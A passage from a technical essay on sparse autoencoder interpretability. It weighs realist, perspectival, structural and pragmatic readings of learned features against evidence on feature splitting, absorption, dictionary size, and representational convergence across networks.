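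A direct test would match neurons' output directions to the latents of SAEs trained on the same layer, then compare when each neuron and its matched latent are active. The baselines would be the overlap between two SAEs that differ only in seed, and the overlap between neurons and SAE latents in a network with random weights. The second is needed because neurons add their directions to the activations that the SAE reconstructs, which may produce some agreement by itself.

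## Enlarging the dictionary

A larger SAE trained on the same network and text has more latents. Plain realism predicts that the extra latents will fill gaps in the list of features until the list is complete.

Larger dictionaries add latents for things the smaller ones missed. They also replace a general latent with several specific ones, a process researchers call feature splitting.

### How a punctuation latent splits

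Suppose a network represents each punctuation mark as a shared "punctuation" part plus a part specific to that mark. The activation is (1, 1, 0, 0) for a comma, (1, 0, 1, 0) for a full stop and (1, 0, 0, 1) for a question mark, where the first number stands for punctuation in general.

If the marks are equally common and the SAE has only one latent available for them, the best direction for that latent is their average, (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This latent is active on all three marks and reconstructs each one roughly.

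A larger SAE could learn four latents, one for punctuation and one for each mark, but then two would be active every time. Three latents, each pointing in the direction of one mark's activation, reconstruct the activations just as perfectly with only one active at a time. An L1 penalty also favours the three, because the total activity is 1.41 instead of 2 when every direction has length 1. Training therefore favours separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues, who use the same example, point out that the language model may still use the general concept. The dictionary contains that concept only as a component that the three specific directions share.

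The old latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each of the new ones and lies in the subspace they span. One split is therefore compatible with every reading, and distinguishing between them requires looking at the pattern as the dictionary keeps growing.

| Pattern | Reading it favours | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The list of latents stops growing | Plain realism | Seen in a toy network, not in a language model |
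| Specific latents nest neatly under general ones | Perspectival | Seen in real networks, but some SAEs enforce it |
| More and more latents cover one unchanged shape | Structural | Derived and simulated; real networks show only limited cases |
| The best size differs by task | Pragmatic | Seen in real networks, in small studies |

Nesting favours the perspectival reading because dictionaries of different sizes would then be like maps at different scales, each partial but consistent with the others. The support is only moderate, because a realist who counts both "punctuation" and "comma" as real features also expects nesting.

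### General latents with holes

Splitting is often less tidy than in the punctuation example. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, yet it was inactive on the token "short". Another latent, active on variants of "short", covered that case instead. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

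To check that the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter, they ablated latents and measured how much less the model favoured the correct letter. On the word "short", ablating this latent had by far the largest effect. They then removed the part of its direction along "starts with S", which they had located with a simple classifier. Ablating what remained had no significant effect. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much.

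Some splits leave no gaps. In another of these SAEs, one latent covered tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another covered those beginning with a capital "L", and anyone looking for the letter can easily find both. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right on most examples.

The cause appears to be the reward for sparsity. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular directions and trained SAEs with four latents. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only with the first, it learned one latent for the first without the second and another for the two combined. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes more generally that training tends to keep two features separate when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the other can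 take. "Punctuation" and "comma" fail that condition, because a comma can't occur without punctuation.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where a single latent clearly takes over.

Absorption is poor evidence against plain realism, because a correct list of features existed and the SAE failed to find it. The same happened in the seed experiments on artificial data, but here the SAE had exactly the right number of latents. Absorption does support the perspectival prediction that latents split where the training rule rewards splitting. It is also a problem for anyone, such as an auditor checking for dangerous features, who treats a dictionary's latents as the list of real features.

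### Sorting new latents from refined ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them using a method they call stitching.

Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the SAE represents the same thing twice, so the researchers replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the new one. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. Latents below 0.7 usually improved reconstruction and counted as new, while those above it usually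 duplicated existing information. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were new relative to the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 on inputs containing the phrase, twice as much as the larger SAE's. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents had a match, so retraining alone doesn't explain the new latents. The matching criterion lets several latents share one match, which helps explain why 94% is so much higher than the overlaps between seeds reported earlier.

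The remaining latents refined those in the smaller dictionary, but not always by splitting a single latent. Some resembled several of those latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

A realist can welcome the new latents, since nobody expects 768 to be enough. It matters more whether enlarging the dictionary eventually stops producing new ones. Reconstruction error fell by 18% with the first doubling and by 6% with the last, so improvement had slowed but not stopped at 98,304 latents. All eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens, which may have been too few for the largest.

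If enlarging a dictionary lowers the error, that is weak evidence of discovery. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution of activations on which 1,000 randomly chosen latents give a lower training loss than the best possible two-latent dictionary.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents in a large dictionary are basic units. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions from one of their larger SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rewrote each direction as a combination of about four of them.

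The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the most similar ordinary latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

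Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones add information, and large dictionaries contain latents that can be broken into parts. The researchers conclude that no single size is likely to give a canonical dictionary, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They leave open the possibility that canonical units exist and that another method could find them.

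The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions and left 45% unexplained. This is far better than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of an unrelated direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. In the punctuation example, the shared part accounts for exactly half of the comma latent's squared length, and the other half belongs to the comma alone. We would expect a result near 55% if many latents combine a general concept with something specific to them. That specific part could be a basic unit, so the experiment shows that the latents are compound but doesn't show that nothing in the network is basic.

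### Latents that survive every enlargement

Peng and colleagues offer a realist explanation of why dictionaries change with size. They assume that a network has a correct list of features and that the SAE uses about the right number of active latents. Under these assumptions, they prove that an SAE too small for the whole list should recover the most common features first, and that larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. General features may disappear at medium sizes, when latents for common combinations replace them, but should return once the dictionary has room for both general and specific features.

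They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Common latents were the most likely to persist.

Some lost latents did return. In one 512-latent dictionary, a single latent covered nearly all inputs beginning with "a". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, it covered only 24% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because new latents had taken over these cases. In the largest dictionaries, a latent for the general category reappeared.

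This dip also vanished when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from forcing the SAE to use too few latents at once. If so, this limit could explain much of what Leask and colleagues found, since the average number of active latents in their SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionaries grew 128-fold.

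But in Chanin and colleagues' tests, SAEs with many active latents responded to tokens that did not begin with the right letter, while SAEs with few active latents missed many tokens that did. No setting they tried removed absorption. The theory requires roughly the right sparsity, and nobody knows what that is for a real network.

Persistence on this scale counts against the idea that dictionaries change freely as they grow. It is less useful for deciding between plain realism and the middle positions, because the training rule shared by all the SAEs could explain it, just as it could explain agreement between seeds. Embedding models may also be more neatly organised than the layers of a language model.

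Even if features persist as the dictionary grows, new ones may keep appearing. The clearest case of a list that stops growing comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which describes a toy network with 64 hidden neurons. The network learned three small tasks, each of which asks whether a set of four bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, so there can only be so many meaningful features. Even here, as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the number of features levelled off only when the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. In a real network, we would not know the right number of features in advance.

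### Covering one curve with more and more latents

A dictionary could also keep growing without revealing anything new. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider an SAE that uses its extra latents to cover ever smaller sections of one curved shape, which they call tiling. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle, which two dimensions can describe completely, and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as they added up to several dozen latents.

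To see when this would crowd out other features, they treat training as a budgeting problem. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The SAE then minimises

total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on that feature. For an ordinary feature, which is either present or absent, one latent is enough. For a manifold, the loss may fall gradually with every latent.

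Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The benefit of adding the next ordinary feature then shrinks like i^−(1+α), and that of adding the next latent on the manifold like n^−(1+β). If β is smaller than α, the manifold's benefit shrinks more slowly, so the manifold takes up a growing share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE that finds ten times as many ordinary features will put about 27 times as many latents on the manifold.

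In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold. Counting latents would have overestimated the number of features more than thirtyfold.

Endless tiling would be good evidence for the structural reading, because the shape would stay the same while the latents divided it differently each time the dictionary grew. But this result comes from a simulation, and it is unclear whether real networks satisfy the condition. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activity falls from the most common to the rarest latents in some Gemma Scope SAEs. They measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. But their formula sets the slope equal to −(1 + α), which would make α negative and rule out runaway tiling. They also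 warn that splitting and absorption distort these frequencies, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether real networks satisfy the condition.

Michaud and colleagues' experiments with artificial shapes give a stronger reason for doubt. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, some SAEs kept benefiting from extra latents up to at least 10,000. When the distance varied, as it would if a network represented the same concept more or less strongly, the benefit stopped at about two latents per dimension. They think the second case is more realistic.

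They also looked for signs of tiling in real networks. Latents that tile a small shape should have almost identical directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had such a close neighbour, and in one SAE they examined, these neighbours were never active. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many close pairs, but these may have been just duplicates.

The character-count features that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a clearer example of tiling. Ten of them cover the curve, with overlapping ranges such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, so two are active at most positions. Finding only ten in a dictionary of 10 million suggests that their number does not grow rapidly with dictionary size, although the search may have missed less regular features. Similar features appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, with some splitting according to line width. The curve supports the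 structural reading, but the recurrence of similar divisions suggests that its division into latents is not arbitrary.

There is broader evidence that the shape of the activations limits what a larger dictionary can achieve. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They measured the curvature and number of dimensions of each layer's activations without using an SAE. These measures predicted, better than layer depth did, how much adding latents would reduce the error in held-out layers.

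Zaher and colleagues then trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes to separate the two effects. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. This fits the structural reading, since properties of the activations explain how the error changes with dictionary size. But the study measured only reconstruction error, so it doesn't show whether the extra latents tile old shapes or represent new features.

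### Several sizes in one dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep general and specific latents together. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

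Suppose the first group in the punctuation example has room for only the general latent. If that latent were inactive on commas, the first group would reconstruct commas badly, even if a later group contained a perfect comma latent. The general latent therefore has to stay active on commas, and later latents can add detail.

On the first-letter test, the change reduced the absorption rate to 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, at an average of 40 active latents per token. One latent was typically enough for each letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. A meta-SAE could explain 42% of the variance in the directions, down from 55%, so the latents shared fewer parts. However, reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance against 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

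This supports the perspectival reading. According to the theory, absorption results from a specific property of the training rule, and absorption almost disappeared when Bussmann and colleagues changed that rule. Their own interpretation is more realist. They think the old rule distorted the features and the new one distorts them less. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE did recover the true directions much better. But on a model trained to play chess, where the positions of the pieces give a known set of features to look for, it showed no clear advantage over other designs.

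The researchers also partly built in the neat nesting, because they chose the number and size of the groups. Three groups gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less. Nesting that appears without preset groups is better evidence. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in an ordinary SAE with 131,072 latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. But texts about hash browns are always about food, so any reasonable summary of the same texts would show some nesting. The comparison still needs a null baseline, such as the same count for a network with random weights.

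### Whether one size is best

If a single dictionary could serve every purpose, as Bussmann and colleagues hope, the pragmatic reading would lose some of its appeal. The results for ordinary SAEs are more favourable to this reading. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied between datasets.

The best dictionary size can also depend on the network. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time by suppressing the latents most specific to that author. They divided the drop in the model's performance on that author by the drop on the others, so a higher score means more selective forgetting.

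| Model | About 4,000 latents | About 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models substantially and slightly harmed the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, the latents for the author to be forgotten overlapped less with those for other authors as the dictionary grew. In GPT-2 Small, they overlapped almost completely at the larger dictionary sizes.

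The purpose was the same in all four cases, so differing purposes can't explain why the best size changed. A realist could say that larger models have more features and so need larger dictionaries. The classification results are better evidence for the pragmatic reading, because the network stayed the same and only the task changed. The evidence is still modest, since the tasks were all of one kind and a realist would also expect a dictionary to do badly on tasks that depend on features it lacks.

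## Comparing the geometry of different networks

The structural reading also predicts that relations should match across separate networks even where their latents differ. Researchers can't compare directions across networks without first specifying a mapping, because each network has its own activation space. Activations in Pythia-70m have 512 numbers, for example, and those in Pythia-160m have 768. Researchers can compare relations without such a mapping by giving both networks the same inputs and checking whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

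Newman's objection means that structuralists have to specify the relation in advance. It could be as loose as whether two inputs are neighbours or as strict as the exact distance between them, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent things increasingly alike as they become more capable, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they think the networks are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data.

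Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model read the captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten other images with the closest activations. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many of the ten neighbours were the same. The score is the average of

(number of shared neighbours) / k

over all the inputs, with k = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so the two typically share one or two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had higher scores.

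A second common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table for each network of the similarities between its representations of every pair of inputs. After subtracting the row and column averages from each table, CKA takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score is 1 when the centred tables are identical apart from scale.

### Why bigger networks look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the size of networks alone can raise their similarity scores, even when the networks have nothing in common.

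One cause is width, the number of dimensions d in the activations. Unrelated activations correlate slightly by chance, and wider networks have more dimensions in which this can happen. With n inputs, the chance level of CKA is roughly proportional to d/n. The chance level for shared neighbours is k/(n − 1), the probability that any one of an input's k neighbours in one network is also among its k neighbours in the other. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.0098, regardless of the networks' width.

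Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA for randomly paired inputs:

chance CKA = √(r₁ × r₂) / (n − 1)

r₁ and r₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two networks, which are smaller than d when most of the variation lies along a few directions. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with 50 effective dimensions each would score 0.05 by chance, and two with 300 each would score 0.29.

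The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while networks with 32 and 40 layers give 1,280. The highest of 1,280 random scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image has the wrong one. They use the same shuffle for every layer, find the best score again, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of these results exceed becomes the threshold τ:

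calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose a small network scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large network's apparent advantage was due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlations for other global measures fell by similar amounts, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and found no agreement above chance. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs were.

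Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Shi and colleagues point out that this correction lets the layers with the most effective dimensions set the threshold for the whole comparison, even if the best real match is between other layers. For the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, calibrating the best score changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead calibrated scores at a fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend kept its original sign. The loss of the global trend may therefore be partly an artefact of the correction, and whether networks also converge globally remains open.

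### Separating scale from distance

The shared-neighbours measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by measuring both relational structure (which inputs are connected) and metric geometry (how far apart they are) at local and global scales.

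For global relational structure, they use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The tree starts with the shortest link and repeatedly adds the next shortest, skipping any that would close a loop. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

Networks can agree on relations but not on distances. For example, suppose network A places four words along a line, with "cat" at 0, "dog" at 1, "car" at 4 and "lorry" at 6. Network B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 12.

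| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | In both trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| car–lorry | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| dog–car | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| cat–car | 4 | 10 | No |
| dog–lorry | 5 | 11 | No |
| cat–lorry | 6 | 12 | No |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the trees are identical, so both relational scores are 1. But the gap between animals and vehicles is three times as wide in B.

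To take distances into account, You and colleagues give each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

Here a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks, after dividing by a typical large distance in each. τ now sets how much a mismatch between them lowers the weight, and is different from the earlier threshold. If we divide by the largest distance for simplicity, the cat–dog link is 1/6 long in A and 1/12 in B. With τ = 1, its weight is 0.5. The car–lorry link also gets 0.5 and the dog–car link gets 0.67, for an average of 0.56. With τ = 0.1, the average is only 0.006.

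CKA would still be 0.96 here, because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates both tables. So two networks can have a high CKA score even when individual distances differ.

Both relational scores were above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability. The next table shows how much of each score remained, on average, when You and colleagues also required distances to agree.

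| Scale | Relational measure | Left at τ = 1 | Left at τ = 0.1 | Left at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared neighbours | 85.6% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| Global | Shared tree links | 83.0% | 34.9% | 5.5% |

The dramatic result in the last column comes from an extremely strict test. At τ = 0.01, a 5% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 0.01, so almost any two networks would score badly. You et al. accept that scores must fall as τ shrinks. They put more emphasis on the flattening of the trend, since more capable models no longer had much of an advantage when distances had to agree closely. They found the same pattern with another distance measure and with pairs of video and language models.

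The first column is easier to interpret. If every shared link differed by the same factor, keeping 85.6% of the score at τ = 1 would mean that the lengths differed by about 17%. This fairly close agreement may mean little, because most distances in high-dimensional spaces are similar anyway. A useful baseline would shuffle the lengths among the shared links to measure how well they agree by chance.

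The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues prove, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the four-word example, two of the three links are of this kind, and only dog–car adds global information. In the real vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The two relational scores may therefore be closely correlated (0.968 across the 204 pairs) partly because they measure much the same thing. The networks shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number rises with model size.

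### How fine the agreement is

Agreement on neighbours can also be coarse. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the share of neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

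The vision and language models' agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, was kept at 1% of the inputs as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall in agreement reflects the finer scale.

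Another result from Koepke and colleagues is more relevant to the structural reading of language models. They gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how each model ordered the distances between photographs of the same kind of thing. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, so language models may agree with one another in much finer detail than they agree with vision models. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the distances, which is the same for networks A and B in the example above.

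Shi and colleagues show why the order might agree when the distances do not. They consider two idealised networks that learn the same relation by bringing matching items together and pushing others apart, but with different training objectives. If the squared distance between two items is D in the first network, it approaches

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the second, where t is a constant. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.73. The larger one is still larger, but the ratio has shrunk from 4 to 2.2. In another simple network, the random starting point determines the distances, and more data does not remove the difference. A common training technique that penalises large weights does. These are mathematical models with strong assumptions, and experiments on networks outside those assumptions contradicted several of the predictions.

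Structuralists can therefore claim with some confidence that networks tend to agree on which inputs are close together, and perhaps on the order of distances when the networks are language models. They have much less evidence that networks share an exact geometry. If two equally capable networks can have different distances between a full stop and a comma, the exact distance in either one may have little to do with what that network has learned.

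### Matching latents across networks

Early work on SAEs also found more agreement between groups of latents than between whole dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and one generation of Google's Gemma with another. They paired each latent in one network with the latent in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar, which required both networks to split text into the same tokens.

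After pairing the latents, the researchers tested whether the latents' directions were arranged similarly in the two models. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds dimensions along which two sets of directions vary together, allowing for rotation and stretching. In middle layers of the two Pythia models, latents that respond to words about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. For countries, the scores were 0.72 and 0.14. In the Gemma models, the country latents scored 0.39, which was not significantly different from the score for random pairs.

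A second measure compares the order of the distances between directions. Its scores were often above chance but much lower than the first measure's, which is at least consistent with distances being less similar across networks. Lan and colleagues probably raised the scores by removing latents that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and by keeping only pairs with a top token in common. This selection makes sense for studying concepts, but it means the results describe the latents that match best.

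More recent work has tried to translate between whole activation spaces. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in their training seed. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed the others' activations badly. From the third layer on, its explained variance was negative, meaning that predicting the average activation would have been more accurate.

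McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best lined up the two copies' activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. The rotations looked completely random, which makes sense if nothing in training favours particular axes for the running total that passes between layers.

If the copies differed only by a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged, they would have exactly the same geometry, and the stronger structural reading would be right about networks with the same design and training data. But a rotation also matches every direction in one copy to a specific direction in the other, so a plain realist could say that both copies have the same features in different coordinates. To distinguish the two readings, we need to know whether individual latents also match after the rotation.

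The latents' activity in the two copies matches only partly, even after the rotation. McCann ran the same text through both copies and used the same SAE for each. The average correlation between a latent's activity in one copy and in the other was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Because both copies used the same SAE, different SAE seeds can't explain the remaining mismatch. However, a latent switches on only above a threshold, so small errors in the alignment could have a large effect on its activity.

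The high explained variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a tiny network that McCann trained to match brackets, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance in another copy's rotated activations, but it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and overall pattern of variation. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show little more than that the copies vary to similar degrees along their main directions. In the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that finding a pair of large models where the rotation didn't improve reconstruction would refute the account. This is a weak test because a rotation fitted to the data will nearly always improve reconstruction.

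McCann also trained separate SAEs on the copies. In the middle layers, nearly every latent had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a similar direction, and the average similarity was above 0.9 without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the activation spaces differing by a random rotation, because the latents' directions should then differ too.

A possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random values and their directions hardly moved during training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an SAE on Pythia-160M whose final directions had a cosine similarity of 0.895 with their random starting values. Two such SAEs with the same starting values would match closely whatever networks they were trained on. Similar directions across networks are therefore poor evidence of shared features unless the SAEs started from different seeds.

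Researchers can train one dictionary for several networks instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 500, for example, has a different direction in each model, but training encourages it to be active on the same text in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The correlation between a latent's activity in different models was 1.8 times as high as the correlation between matched latents from separately trained SAEs.

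This suits a structuralist, because the models share a pattern of activity across inputs rather than a direction. But the training objective rewards that pattern, since training selects the same latents for all four models and requires each model's latents to help reconstruct the others' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured agreement may come from this. They reduce the problem by selecting latents separately for each model during testing, but the encoders were still trained to produce matching latents. Running the same procedure on networks with random weights would show how much agreement the encoders' training can create.

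*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports the extent of such agreement in a similar dictionary. For the typical latent among 590 candidates, about 57% of the inputs on at least one of two models' lists of strongest examples were on both lists.

### From agreement to reality

Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that what they agree on is real when the networks learned independently. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect the broad agreement they found between vision and language models.

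Some similarity between networks doesn't require any learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal this problem, because even untrained networks process the same words consistently. A comparison therefore needs a baseline with random weights as well as the shuffled-input baseline that Gröger and colleagues' correction provides.

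A network's design also matters after training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three models that read text from left to right than between any of them and a model that reads in both directions. Design predicted agreement better than which organisation trained the models or where their data came from. But the number of shared neighbours did not separate the two groups, which is another sign that the looser relation is more widely shared.

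Even perfect agreement on relations would not show what the activations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of alignment compare patterns of activation without establishing their content. In the four-word example, the networks could produce the same arrangement by distinguishing animals from vehicles, living things from machines, or words common in pet-care articles from words common in traffic reports. This may not be a problem for structuralists, who make claims about the arrangement itself, but the Platonic hypothesis requires the arrangement to represent reality.

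Shared training data is therefore a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis than for the structural reading. Two networks can have the same arrangement of activations because they share training data, but the arrangement is still a fact about each network, and we could have measured it in one without looking at the other.

For the same reason, agreement between networks adds only a little to the case for the structural reading of one network. It suggests that the arrangement isn't an accident of a single training run, but it doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement or that no direction within it is special. Plain realism also predicts agreement on relations, because networks with the same features should arrange their inputs in similar ways. The structural reading gains an advantage only if relations agree more than latents do, after allowing for chance and for the disagreement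 between SAEs trained on a single network. No study described here makes that full comparison, and a likelihood ratio much above 1.5 to one in favour of the structural reading over plain realism would be hard to justify.

Researchers could measure how much of the agreement comes from shared data by training pairs of networks on text collections that overlap completely, partly or not at all. Even with no overlap, the texts would describe the same world, often in the same phrases. But if shared neighbours disappeared as the overlap shrank, agreement between today's models would mostly be evidence about their training data.

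## Following features through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained network to a narrower purpose, such as answering questions in a chat. The fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights, so researchers can compare directions in the two networks without first finding a rotation to align them. They can also see what happens to a latent when the network around it changes.

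### What could survive

Much of a network survives fine-tuning whichever reading is right. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training disturbs the structure of a model's weights far less than pretraining does, and attributes this to the much smaller amount of data. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) adds a qualification. The few directions with the strongest influence in each weight matrix had turned until they were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, while the rest had barely moved. (That comparison paired directions by rank, so two that had only swapped places would also look perpendicular.)

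The finding that most latents survive fine-tuning is therefore about equally likely on every reading. A latent is informative when one of its properties survives and another doesn't. For example, a latent for full stops could keep its direction but also become active on commas. It could stay active on the same texts but no longer affect the output. Or its direction could turn together with those of all its neighbours, so that the angles between them stay the same, as the structural reading predicts.

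### Running the old dictionary on the new network

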